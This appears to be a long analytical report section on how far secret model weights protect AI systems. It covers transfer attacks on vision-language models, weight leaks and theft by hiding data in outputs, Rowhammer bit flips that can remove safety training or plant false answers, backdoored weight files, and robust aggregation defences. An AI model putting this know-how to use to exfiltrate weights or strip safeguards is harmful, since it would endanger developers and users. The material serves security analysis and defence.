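| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 80.9% |
| Grok | 37.6% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40.9% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5% | 79.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 23.9% | 64.6% |
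| GLM-4.6V | 52.2% | 84.7% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 31.1% | 62.3% |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 17.0% | 70.6% |
| Average | 36.2% | 77.1% |

Some of these targets are less secret or less powerful than the paper's phrase "frontier commercial" suggests. Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.6V and MiMo V2.5 have public weights, although the researchers attacked them through a commercial interface without using those weights. The Gemini and Step targets are light versions of their makers' models. The paper gives the Grok version as 4.3 in its main results but as 4.1 Fast in its list of model identifiers.

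The new method succeeded 81.4% of the time on average against GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and 77.5% against the four models with public weights. Nobody outside the companies can run a white-box attack on the commercial models, so exactly how much secrecy protects them is unknown. It is at most 18.6 percentage points on this measure, because even a perfect attack would succeed only that much more often. A company that had tested only with M-Attack would have badly overestimated that protection.

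These were targeted attacks, which rarely transferred between image classifiers in the 2017 study described earlier. Success is easier here in one respect, because the model only has to report roughly the subject the attacker wants, rather than one exact label out of a thousand.

### How the study judged success

For each attack, the target model described both the altered picture and the picture it was meant to resemble. A language model then rated how similar the two descriptions were, from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted any rating above 0.5 as a success. They had told the language model to ignore small details and to give between 0.5 and 0.7 to descriptions of the same subject with details missing. The average rating across the ten services was 0.648, within that range.

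Many successes were only partial. In one example, the attacker wanted models to describe a picture of a motorboat as sheep in a field. Most models' descriptions mentioned sheep, but several placed them in a truck, a trailer or a speedboat, and some called the picture surreal or edited. A person reading such a description might notice that something is wrong, but an automated system that only checks for sheep would not.

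Nie and colleagues repeated the scoring on 19 models with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. Success fell steadily as the threshold rose, and for many models it was close to zero at the highest thresholds. The 77.1% average therefore measures how often the attack changes the apparent subject of a picture, and is weak evidence of how often it makes a model describe the attacker's chosen scene accurately.

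The attack also succeeds less often when the changes to the picture are smaller. On six of the services, the average success rate fell from 81.4% with changes of up to 16 to 67.3% with changes of up to 12, and to 47.7% with changes of up to 8. The rate fell most on Kimi K2.5, from 79.7% to 25%, while on GPT-5.4 it fell from 77.2% to 52%.

Two further tests did not use similarity ratings. In the first, six models answered questions about ordinary pictures and then about altered ones. Their average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1%, so the attack often kept the models from answering correctly even when it didn't reproduce the chosen scene well.

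In the second test, models had to say whether pictures contained unsafe content such as violence. The attack reduced detection from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker needs only a wrong answer, so the test closely matches a real threat. However, the models were moderating on the researchers' instructions, and the experiment did not measure the companies' own moderation systems, which may combine several models and other checks.

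Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably help, since the model still starts from the same misleading picture. The attack against GPT-5.5 succeeded 64% of the time with no reasoning and 70% with a high level of reasoning.

### Text attacks on language models

Text attacks transfer less consistently than these image attacks. Zou, Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that text prepared on public language models often made some commercial chatbots give answers their makers had tried to prevent, but almost never worked on another company's chatbot. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy found that such text often failed to transfer even between public models, and that the kind of safety training a model had received made a large difference.

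Secret weights may therefore give more protection against text attacks than against image attacks. But many attacks on chatbots, unlike the image attacks in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, come from people who use the service and reword their prompts after each refusal. These people don't need a surrogate model or gradients, so secrecy does little to stop them.

### Models extracted from devices and copied from their scores

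One of the clearest cases of lost secrecy outside the laboratory involved a model on customers' own devices. In August 2021, Apple announced that it would check photographs for known images of child abuse before users uploaded them to iCloud. A model named NeuralHash would reduce each photograph to a short fingerprint and compare it with those of the known images. Later that month, a developer found NeuralHash inside existing versions of Apple's operating systems and rebuilt it in a standard format. Within a day, other people used the copy to make two quite different pictures with the same fingerprint.

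Apple replied that this was not the final version of the model, and that a second, secret model on its servers would check any matches. This would have made an attack harder, because an attacker would also have had to fool a model they could not examine. The case also shows that a company may have little time to react once a model is on its customers' devices. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

In 2019, security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers copied the company Proofpoint's spam filter without taking anything from a device. The filter wrote its scores into the headers of the emails it processed. Pearce and Landers collected the scores, trained a copy of the filter on them and studied the copy to learn what wording would get an email a better score. They called the attack Proof Pudding.

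The Proof Pudding attack used the same steps as the laboratory experiments with surrogate models, but against a product that companies relied on for protection. Proofpoint had kept the model secret but published its outputs in far more detail than recipients needed.

### Leaked weights and alleged copying

The best-known leaks of language-model weights came through people who had permission to use them. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, a copy appeared on a public file-sharing network. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model that resembled one of Mistral's. The company's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model.

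Neither leak required an attacker to break into the developer's computers. When a developer shares weights with a partner, the partner must also keep them secret, and one careless or dishonest employee there can leak them. Meta had given LLaMA to many outsiders, so that leak is weak evidence of how well a company can protect weights it never shares.

A leak can also help people attack other companies' models. Zou and colleagues prepared their 2023 text attacks partly on Vicuna, which university researchers had built from LLaMA. They did not need the LLaMA leak, since Meta had offered the model to researchers. But once weights are public, anyone can use them as a surrogate to prepare attacks, and the target's owner cannot prevent this.

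AI laboratories have also accused competitors of copying their models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month.

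If Anthropic's figures are right, each account averaged about 670 exchanges. A per-account limit strict enough to stop such a campaign could also get in the way of ordinary customers. However, the figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused.

Distillation copies a model's behaviour without revealing its weights. The alleged purpose here was to build better products, and a distilled copy need not be a good surrogate for adversarial attacks. In the experiments with copied image classifiers, a copy's fidelity to the original and the success of attacks transferred from it could differ widely. Attackers may also not need to distil a commercial model to fool it, given what Nie and colleagues achieved with public CLIP models.

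### Theft of closed weights

None of these cases involved an outsider stealing the weights of a model that its developer had kept entirely to itself. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of that kind as of December 2025.

The lack of confirmed cases may not last. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes protecting weights from the most capable adversaries as one of the hardest problems in AI security. File size has been one obstacle for thieves. A model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights takes up 3.6 terabytes, and an unusually large transfer could alert the owner.

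Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, studied how much compression would shorten such a theft. They imagine an attacker who has already broken into a server and can read the weights, but can only send them out by hiding data in the model's ordinary answers to accounts the attacker controls. The time required is:

days = (model size × compression ratio) / (output per account per day × number of accounts × share of output that can carry hidden data)

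Their estimates are 200,000 accounts, a tenth of the output available for hidden data, and a compression ratio of 1/32. The time then depends mostly on what kind of output the accounts receive:

| Daily output to each account | Full-size weights | Compressed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, with 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | About 4.5 hours |

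The researchers summarise the effect as a reduction from months to days, which fits the middle row. A service that returned only text would still have about six months to notice the theft.

Compression helps a thief most when the owner watches the servers fairly well. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day. In the middle row, the thief would then escape detection 89% of the time without compression and 99.6% of the time with it. If the daily chance of detection were 5%, compression would raise the thief's chance of success from about 0.2% to 83%. The researchers acknowledge that the formula leaves out the possibility that faster or busier theft is easier to detect.

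The tests of compression itself used much smaller models. The method groups similar sets of weights, stores one representative for each group, and retrains the restored model to repair some of the damage from compression. Developers who compress a model for everyday use need it to run immediately, but a thief can spend time and money repairing it first.

The original version of Qwen2-1.5B, a public model with 1.5 billion weights, answered 56.5% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. After it was compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, about a fourteenth of its original size, and retrained, it scored 54.9%. At 0.58 bits, it scored 48.4%. The larger Qwen2-7B lost more, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits, but it also received much less retraining.

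A ratio of 1/32 leaves 0.5 bits per weight, less than in any of these MMLU tests. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress better. Llama-3-70B's restored weights stayed close to the originals even at 0.1 bits per weight, but the researchers did not test how well the restored model worked. The estimate for a model with 1.8 trillion weights is therefore an extrapolation from much smaller models.

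Someone who steals weights to attack the original model may be able to tolerate more damage to the copy than someone who wants to sell a rival service, because a surrogate only has to roughly match the original. Nobody has yet measured how well attacks transfer from a compressed and repaired copy, but such a copy would probably be a better surrogate than an unrelated public model.

Brown and colleagues also tried several defences. Training a model to be harder to compress made the compressed file only 3% to 10% larger. They hid a mark in the weights that recorded when and where the owner stored that copy. The mark took a tenth of a second to add and survived further ordinary training, but the researchers did not test whether a thief who knew about it could remove it. A mark like this can help an owner trace a copy that later appears in public, though it cannot stop the theft. According to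 the company, the leaked Mistral model carried such a mark.

### What the records leave out

The public leaks are known because someone posted the weights where anyone could find them. A government or competitor that stole a model for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the owner might never notice. An owner who did notice could stay silent to avoid alarming customers or revealing how the thief got in.

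If any one theft had a 10% chance of passing all three steps, three separate thefts of weights would still leave a 73% chance of finding no confirmed case, and ten would leave a 35% chance. The true percentage is unknown, so Bengio and colleagues' finding is good evidence against frequent, careless theft but much weaker evidence against a few well-planned thefts.

Published tests also have gaps. Carlini and colleagues could attack only models whose owner agreed beforehand, and they withheld some of what they learned. Criminals who fool a commercial system are unlikely to publish their methods, so successful attacks look rarer than they are. But researchers have little incentive to write up failed attacks, and they usually report the settings in which a new method works best, which makes a typical attempt look more likely to succeed than it is. Because nobody counts the attempts, these records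 can show that a kind of attack is possible but not how often it succeeds in practice.

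## Experiments that alter the weights of a running model

An attacker who changes the weights of a running model can make it give wrong answers to everyone who uses it. Secrecy hinders some of these attacks more than others, depending on what the attacker wants the altered model to do.

### What one flipped bit does

Computers store a weight as a row of bits. FP16, a common 16-bit format, uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the digits. It stores the weight 0.01 as 1.28 × 2⁻⁷, where the digit bits encode 1.28 and the exponent bits, 01000, encode 2⁻⁷. Flipping the first exponent bit gives 11000, which encodes 2⁹, so the weight becomes 1.28 × 2⁹, or about 655.

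A single flip makes the weight 65,536 times as large. If the pixel's brightness is 0.5, the flip adds about 328 to the stop-sign model's total, which was 1.5 for one photograph. The model then reports a stop sign in every picture where that pixel isn't very dark. If the weight was −0.01, the total falls by about 328 instead and the model misses the stop signs.

An attacker can choose this bit without knowing the weight, because in FP16 the first exponent bit is 0 for every weight between −1 and 1. Nearly all the weights in a typical network lie in that range, so the flip has the same effect on almost any of them. Keeping the weights secret hides only the sign, so the attacker can't predict which of the two failures will follow. BF16, another 16-bit format, has eight exponent bits, so the same flip multiplies a small weight by 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

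Developers often shrink a model by storing each weight as an integer from −128 to 127 (INT8). If each step is worth 0.0005, a weight of 0.01 is stored as 20. Flipping the first bit changes 20 to −108, which makes the weight −0.054. When that weight multiplies a pixel of brightness 0.5, the flip lowers the stop-sign total by only 0.032. The attacker has to alter about 47 such weights to bring the total from 1.5 to zero.

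Secrecy makes more difference here. The same flip turns −0.01 into 0.054, which raises the total by 0.032. An attacker who knows the weights' signs can flip bits in positive weights only, but if an attacker picks weights at random, the changes mostly cancel. About 2,200 random flips typically move the total by 1.5, and it is as likely to rise as to fall.

In *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), Rakin, He and Fan found a similar gap in a real network, an 8-bit version of the image classifier ResNet-18 with 93 million bits of weights. Flipping 13 carefully chosen bits lowered its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, while flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than 1%. To choose the bits, they computed how fast the loss changed with each weight, tried the most promising flips in every layer, kept the most damaging one and repeated the search. This method requires a full copy of the weights.

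### Rowhammer on a graphics card

These calculations don't cover how an attacker would flip a bit in someone else's memory. A hardware fault called Rowhammer makes this possible. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. If a program accesses one row repeatedly and quickly, charge leaks from the rows beside it and some of their bits flip. The attacker needs to run a program on the same machine as the victim, but doesn't need permission to access the victim's data.

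Only some memory cells are weak enough to flip. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026), a paper on attacking language models, reports 5,490,033 bits that could be flipped in a desktop computer with two 4-gigabyte memory modules. If the count covers both modules, that is about one bit in 12,500. An attacker who wants to flip a particular bit must therefore get the computer to store it in a weak cell.

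Most large AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to use Rowhammer to flip bits in GPU memory. They tested four banks, or sections, of the memory on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card, and found only eight bits that flipped. They then showed that a user who shares the card can get a victim's model stored where one of those bits is. A single flip lowered the accuracy of each of five image classifiers from as high as 80% to below 1%.

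The attack exploits the way FP16 stores numbers, so hiding the values of the weights would do little to prevent it. But the attacker needs to know the number format and how the model is laid out in memory. Flipping bits completely at random is much less dangerous, since only one bit in 16 is the first exponent bit.

An owner would probably notice a classifier that was almost always wrong. Reloading the weights from disk also undoes the bit flip. Such crude attacks suit someone who wants to disrupt a service, but an attacker who wants the damage to go unnoticed has to choose the bits more carefully.

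### Quiet changes that need the weights

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SilentStriker*, looked for bit flips that make a language model answer wrongly but still write fluently. They had the model answer a few simple questions and picked out the words that carried the content, such as "Everest" and "Himalayas". They then searched for flips that made those words less likely without making the text as a whole less natural. The search uses gradients computed from the model's weights.

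Flipping 50 bits in an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, a public language model with 8 billion weights, lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 65.7% to 7.6%. GPT-4o rated how natural the answers sounded on a scale of 0 to 100, and the average rating fell from 66.0 to 61.1. An earlier method, GenBFA, lowered both the accuracy and the rating to zero because the model produced gibberish.

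Other flips can remove a model's safety training. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier attack called PrisonBreak, in which three flips cut LLaMA-2-7B's refusals of harmful requests by 86%, while the model kept 98% of its accuracy on ordinary tasks. PrisonBreak also assumes that the attacker has the weights.

*TFL* shows how to make a model give a particular false answer. The attacker chooses a question, such as who was the first president of the United States, and a wrong answer, such as John Adams. Flipping the first exponent bit is too destructive for this purpose and made the program fail in tests. Guo and colleagues therefore allowed only flips that kept each weight within the normal range for its layer. They ranked the possible flips by their effect on the chosen answer, then tested the top 100 for side effects on unrelated questions.

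Flipping between 3 and 14 bits in the weights made each of three language models give false answers to two questions. Plausible answers took fewer flips. One flip made Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison, the ninth president, but it took eight to make it name "Sakiko", an unrelated Japanese name. Storing the weights as 8-bit integers (INT8) gave almost no protection, since the three models took 4, 7 and 13 flips in INT8 and 3, 7 and 14 in BF16. The limited range of INT8 therefore protects mainly against attackers who don't know which bits to flip.

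Guo and colleagues describe the side effects as minor, but their main comparison doesn't include scores from before the attack. Xu and colleagues found that the 8-bit Llama model scored 74.8% on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, before any attack. Guo and colleagues measured only 36% after the *TFL* attack. The two teams may have run the test differently, but Guo and colleagues also list a score of 61% for the same model after PrisonBreak. *TFL* therefore probably damaged the model's knowledge of many facts besides the two it targeted. The model scored 65% in mathematics after *TFL*, close to the 65.7% that Xu and colleagues measured before any attack.

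The physical part of the experiment is also limited. Guo and colleagues set up their Rowhammer attack on a desktop computer with 8 gigabytes of DDR3, an old type of memory. Even the smallest of their models takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so it would not have fit in that memory. The accuracy figures presumably come from bit flips they simulated on other machines.

### A public model in place of the secret one

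Attackers can try to fool a secret model with images they prepared on a surrogate. *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to bit flips. The attacker knows the target's architecture and has a public model of the same design, but doesn't have the target's weights or data. For example, a hospital might disclose which design its language model uses but keep the weights private.

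The attacker runs ordinary text through the public model and finds the layer that most changes the spread of the model's internal values. The attacker ranks each weight in that layer by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input, then flips the first bit of each top-ranked weight in turn and keeps the flip that does the most damage. This search requires no gradients. The researchers estimate that it needs about 34 gigabytes of memory for an 8-billion-weight model, half as much as earlier methods.

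In 4-bit versions of four language models, between 1 and 24 bit flips lowered scores on the MMLU knowledge test to 22.9–24.7%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers found the flips using one set of science questions, and those flips also ruined the models' performance on unrelated tests. When the researchers used some of the test questions to guide the search, they could also push models towards always choosing option C. The success rate on that measure rose from 17–26% to at least 90%.

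| Experiment | What the attacker must know | Bits flipped | Effect | How the bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bit-Flip Attack* | All weights, some data | 13 | Image classifier falls from 69.8% to 0.1% | Simulated |
| Lin and colleagues, *GPUHammer* | Number format, place in memory | 1 | Five image classifiers fall below 1% | Physically, in GPU memory |
| Xu and colleagues | All weights | 50 | Mathematics score falls from 65.7% to 7.6%, text stays fluent | Simulated |
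| Guo and colleagues | All weights | 3–14 | Chosen false answers to two questions | Simulated, with a physical test on desktop memory |
| Almalky and colleagues | Architecture, a public model of the same design | 1–24 | Language models do no better than guessing | Simulated |

Almalky and colleagues say that fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular job) leaves the vulnerable positions unchanged. This is plausible because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. But their experiments vary the test questions, not the weights, so the "secret" model has the same weights as the public one. They haven't shown that the attack works on a model whose weights differ.

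Bit flips chosen by studying a public model would probably fail on a model that its developer trained from scratch. The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary, so two training runs that start from different random weights are unlikely to put the same function in the same position. Altered images can fool both models because both respond to similar patterns in the data, whereas a list of memory positions has no connection to those patterns. Secret weights may therefore protect better against carefully chosen bit flips than against altered images, provided that no public model shares the target's origins.

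### Access to the whole memory

Later attacks on GPUs removed much of the need to choose bits carefully. A graphics card keeps page tables, which record where each program's data is and what the program may access. In GPUBreach, which researchers at the University of Toronto disclosed in April 2026, an ordinary program uses Rowhammer to corrupt these tables. According to The Hacker News, the program can then read and write any part of the GPU's memory. The researchers used this access to steal cryptographic keys and to lower a model's accuracy. They also exploited bugs in Nvidia's driver to gain root access, which is full control of the host computer.

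Two other attacks from the same period, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also gained access to GPU memory through the page tables. GeForge works only if the computer's owner has turned off the IOMMU, a component that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach, while GPUBreach works with it on.

For a secret model, an attacker's ability to read the weights is as serious as the ability to change them. *SilentStriker* and *TFL* assume that the attacker already has the weights, which is a strong assumption about a closed model. An attacker with GPUBreach's access would not need them beforehand, and could copy them from the card, work out the changes on another machine and then write those changes directly, without having to keep the number of bit flips small.

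The size of the largest models limits this attack somewhat, because their owners divide the weights among many GPUs and an attacker who takes over one GPU gets only part of the model. However, an attacker who fully controls the host computer could also gain access to the other GPUs in that machine.

### Error correction and GPUThor

All these GPU attacks failed if the card's error-correcting code (ECC) was on. ECC stores extra bits alongside the data to detect and correct errors. Researchers believe that workstation cards like the A6000 store one extra byte for each 16-byte block. This is enough to repair one flipped bit in a block and to detect two. If three bits flip, the card can treat them as a single error, change a correct bit and continue using the wrong data.

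After GPUHammer, Nvidia recommended that owners turn ECC on. According to Lin and colleagues, ECC slows the A6000 by up to 10% and reduces its usable memory by 6.25%. Several cloud services leave ECC off by default.

ECC works well as long as bit flips are rare, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make them common. With ECC off, the attack flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on the four workstation cards tested, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. On the A6000, it flipped about 114,000 bits per gigabyte, compared with 758 for the best earlier attack.

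The number of blocks with two flips grows much faster than the number of flips. If n flips fall at random among m blocks, about n²/2m pairs will share a block. The four banks the researchers tested on the A5000 contain about 16.8 million blocks. GPUHammer's method flipped 658 bits there, which gives an expected 0.013 pairs. GPUThor flipped 94,389 bits, about 143 times as many, which gives an expected 266 pairs. The researchers counted 306 blocks with two flips and two with three, which is fairly close to the number expected by chance.

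News reports disagree about what GPUThor achieved with ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says that the attack gave root access on all four cards. Root's *GPUThor* (2026), written for the security company Kaspersky, says that the researchers could not demonstrate arbitrary code execution and only claim that it is possible.

The paper supports neither account. Lin and colleagues tested ECC only on their own A6000, because the cloud provider from which they rented the A4000, A4500 and A5000 did not let them turn it on. They report that an ordinary program gained root access with ECC turned on for the A6000. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) also limits the result to that card. The Next Web presents the paper's totals of 387 double flips and two triple flips as results with ECC on, but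 they come from the tests with ECC off.

Nvidia's security notice is consistent with the paper. According to OSG (2026), a group that coordinates shared computing for researchers, the notice lists all four cards as vulnerable to bit flips and warns owners not to treat ECC as complete protection. Nvidia adds that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host computer. This advice is hard to reconcile with the experiment, because Lin and colleagues had the IOMMU on. An IOMMU may still help against simpler attacks such as GeForge.

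The researchers got past ECC in two ways. Triple flips can escape detection, as expected from the code's design. The card detects double flips but takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the program, which can use the corrupted data in that time.

An attacker who only wants to cause disruption has an easier task. On the A6000 with ECC on, the researchers caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour on average, according to the paper's introduction. The Next Web and CyberInsider (2026) report one reset every two hours. Each error stops every job on the card until someone resets it. After nine errors in one memory bank, the card reports itself as defective.

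ECC still makes it much harder to alter particular weights by hammering them directly. It repairs a single flip in a block, and two flips in the same block stop the card almost at once. In 16 days of hammering across the four cards, the researchers found only two blocks with three flips, and an attacker would need a useful weight to be stored in one of them. Attacks on the page tables are a greater danger to a model, since one success there gives access to all the weights on the card.

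### Data-centre memory

The four cards in these experiments use GDDR6 memory. Nvidia's main data-centre products for training and running large models use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In 2025, Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the A100, a data-centre card with HBM. According to CyberInsider, Nvidia said that GPUThor's patterns also caused no flips on the HBM2e devices it tested.

These results are encouraging, but they depend on the hammering pattern. When Lin and colleagues ran the older GPUHammer attack on an A4500, they got 19 bit flips. Their newer pattern, which they designed around the built-in defences of GDDR6, produced 18,756 on the same card. If a pattern designed for one kind of memory fails on another, that is only weak evidence that the second kind is safe.

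Researchers know least about HBM3 and HBM3e, the memory in the H100 and later cards, where nobody has publicly demonstrated bit flips. In 2025, Lin and colleagues said the H100 was not currently affected, inferring from its design that error correction inside the memory chips probably masks single flips. They warned that patterns causing several flips at once might get past this correction. TecnoAndroid's *GPUThor, l'attacco che aggira l'ECC delle GPU NVIDIA* reports that the *GPUThor* paper describes these newer memory types as potentially vulnerable for the same reason.

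Some data-centre cards use GDDR6, including the Nvidia A10, which OSG has had in its network. Nvidia has not confirmed that the A10 is vulnerable, and the researchers did not test it.

### Altered weight files

An attacker who can write to a model's files or to the memory of the program running it can change the model's weights without a hardware fault. Costales, Mao and colleagues demonstrated this in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Their attacker has already put malicious software on the victim's computer and uses it to overwrite some of a running model's weights. The altered model works normally on most inputs but gives the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a certain pattern, called a trigger. This hidden response is called a backdoor.

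The attacker needs a copy of the model to compute the weight changes beforehand, which is done by retraining a small part of it. Secrecy gives little protection because software that can overwrite a program's memory can usually read it too. Costales and colleagues kept the changes small so that the attacker's software would have less data to download and write, and would be less likely to attract attention.

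Other attackers alter the file and wait for victims to download it. In 2023, the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this with GPT-J-6B, a public language model from the research group EleutherAI. It used a published editing method to change one fact, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. It then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. The edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points on a standard test of recognising toxic language.

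The attack on GPT-J-6B required no secret information because the original weights were public. The owner of a secret model avoids this risk by not downloading the model from strangers. But many private models start as public ones, and a company that fine-tunes an altered file may unknowingly keep the alteration.

An insider can alter a model even if it never leaves the company. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin showed in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) that someone with access to the weights can build a backdoor by editing them directly, without touching the training data, so a company that inspected only its data would miss it.

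Inspecting the weights may also fail to reveal a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe a backdoor that works like a digital signature, in that only someone with a secret key can construct an input that triggers it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can tell the altered model from the original with any feasible number of queries. The researchers also prove that, for one simple kind of network, even an inspector with all the weights and training data can't find a related type of backdoor. The proof doesn't cover large language models, but it rules out any general method of finding every backdoor by inspection.

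Secrecy can make altered weights harder to discover. Outsiders can compare a public model's file with a known good copy, for example with a checksum, a short number computed from the whole file. Customers of a closed model never see the file, so they have to rely on the company's checks.

### Whether the attacker could do something worse

Someone who controls the computer that runs a model can already steal its data, read its users' questions or turn it off, so being able to change a few weights may add little. This applies to GPUBreach and GPUThor once the attacker has root access, and to live trojans, which begin with malicious software already on the machine. It is also a reason to doubt that criminals will adopt such attacks soon, since stolen passwords and ordinary software bugs are usually easier to use. Sims notes in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation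 GPUs* that nobody has reported a Rowhammer attack outside research.

However, some of these attackers start with little or no access. In *GPUHammer*, the attacker is another customer on a shared GPU, with no permission to read or change the victim's data. The publisher of an altered file has no access to the victim's computer. Changing the weights may be the most harmful thing these attackers can do.

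An altered model can also be more useful to an attacker than a stolen or broken one. Its owner will quickly notice if the service stops, but may not notice if the model gives one false answer or approves one kind of malicious file. An alteration to the model's stored file survives every restart and reaches every machine that loads a copy.

The objection is weakest when the attacker is an insider. An engineer whose job includes replacing weight files may have no access to customers' data or the company's other systems, and already knows most of what the company keeps secret from outsiders.

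## Limiting what one supplier of data can change

An attacker who cannot reach a model's weights may still be able to supply it with false data. Developers collect training examples from many people, weather services combine readings from many countries, and chatbots search web pages that anyone can publish. Developers can guard against this by designing the system so that no single supplier can change the output much, whatever they send.

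### What an influence bound is

Suppose n parties each send a report, x₁ to xₙ, and a rule f turns the reports into one number. The rule has an influence bound of B if

|f(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ) − f(x₁, …, xᵢ′, …, xₙ)| ≤ B

for every party i, every possible set of reports and every replacement xᵢ′. In other words, replacing one party's report with anything at all moves the output by at most B. If m parties are hostile, their reports can be replaced one at a time. Each replacement moves the output by at most B, so together they move it by at most mB.

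The bound holds without secrecy because it covers every possible replacement. An attacker who knows the rule, the weights and everyone else's reports can find the most harmful false report more easily, but even that report cannot move the output by more than B. In the stop-sign model, by contrast, knowing the weights made an attacker's changes about 100 times as effective.

A bound on how far one party can move a number can also protect a decision based on that number. Suppose a weather service issues a heat warning at 40 degrees and no party can move its forecast by more than 0.5 degrees. If the forecast is 39.2, no single party can trigger a false warning. This calculation is a certificate, a proof that the decision cannot change while the attacker controls no more than a stated number of parties, here one. A forecast of 39.7 gets no certificate, even if every report is honest, because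 one party might be able to raise it to 40.

### Means and medians

Suppose the service averages the readings of 20 stations. A reading that is 200 degrees too high raises the average by 10 degrees, and one that is 2,000 degrees too high raises it by 100. A plain mean therefore doesn't limit how much one station can change the result.

The service can limit each station's effect on the average by clipping each reading to within 5 degrees of the temperature it expected. A reading 200 degrees above the expected temperature then counts as 5 degrees above it. One station can move its clipped reading by at most 10 degrees, from 5 below the expected temperature to 5 above, which moves the average of the 20 readings by 10/20, or 0.5 degrees. Three hostile stations can move it by at most 1.5 degrees. The expected temperature has to come from a source that the stations cannot influence, or hostile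 stations could shift the limits.

Clipping makes the average less accurate in unusual weather. If all 20 stations correctly report a temperature 8 degrees above the expected one, the clipped average is only 5 degrees above it. Raising the limit to 10 degrees would fix this, but would also let each station move the average by up to one degree.

The median can be calculated without an expected temperature. With 20 readings in order, it is halfway between the 10th and 11th. If the 9th to 12th readings are 14.9, 15.0, 15.2 and 15.3 degrees, the median is 15.1. A station that replaces a low reading with a false high one can raise the median to at most 15.25, halfway between the old 11th and 12th readings, however high the false reading is.

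However, the median puts no fixed limit on how far one station can move the result. If ten stations report 10 degrees and ten report 20, the median is 15, and one station that switches from 10 to 20 raises it to 20. How far one station can move the median depends on how closely the others agree. The median has the advantage of staying within the range of the honest readings as long as no more than nine of the 20 stations are hostile, whereas nine hostile stations could move the clipped mean by 4.5 degrees.

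### Letting separately trained models vote

Several classifiers can be combined by voting, since their labels cannot be averaged. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k separate parts, trains one model on each part and outputs the label with the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the example itself, so an attacker who adds an example cannot affect where the others go.

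A developer can apply the same idea to suppliers by giving each supplier's data to only one model. A hostile supplier then controls at most one vote, however many false examples they send.

Suppose 50 models vote on a picture. "Stop" gets 31 votes, "yield" gets 12 and other labels share the remaining seven. A hostile supplier can do no worse than turn one vote for "stop" into a vote for "yield", which cuts the lead from 19 votes to 17. After nine such changes, "stop" still wins by 22 votes to 21, but a tenth would make "yield" the winner. Nine hostile suppliers therefore cannot change the output, even if they work together and know everything about all 50 models.

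Ties need a fixed rule. If "yield" had started with 13 votes, nine changes would have produced a 22–22 tie. The vote would then survive nine hostile suppliers if the rule favours "stop" in a tie, but only eight if it favours "yield". In general, the number of hostile suppliers the leading label survives is

⌊(a − b − t) / 2⌋

where a is its number of votes, b is the rival's, and t is 1 if the rival wins ties and 0 if it loses them. The brackets mean rounding down. The developer calculates this for every rival label and uses the lowest result. With 31 votes against 12, it is nine under either rule.

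Levine and Feizi prove this result for an attacker who can add or remove a limited number of individual examples. Altering an example can count as two changes, because the altered version may go to a different part from the original. If the developer assigns all of a supplier's examples to the same model, that supplier counts only once. But a supplier who provides only one kind of picture would then leave the other models without it, so splitting the data by supplier may make the vote less accurate than splitting it by example.

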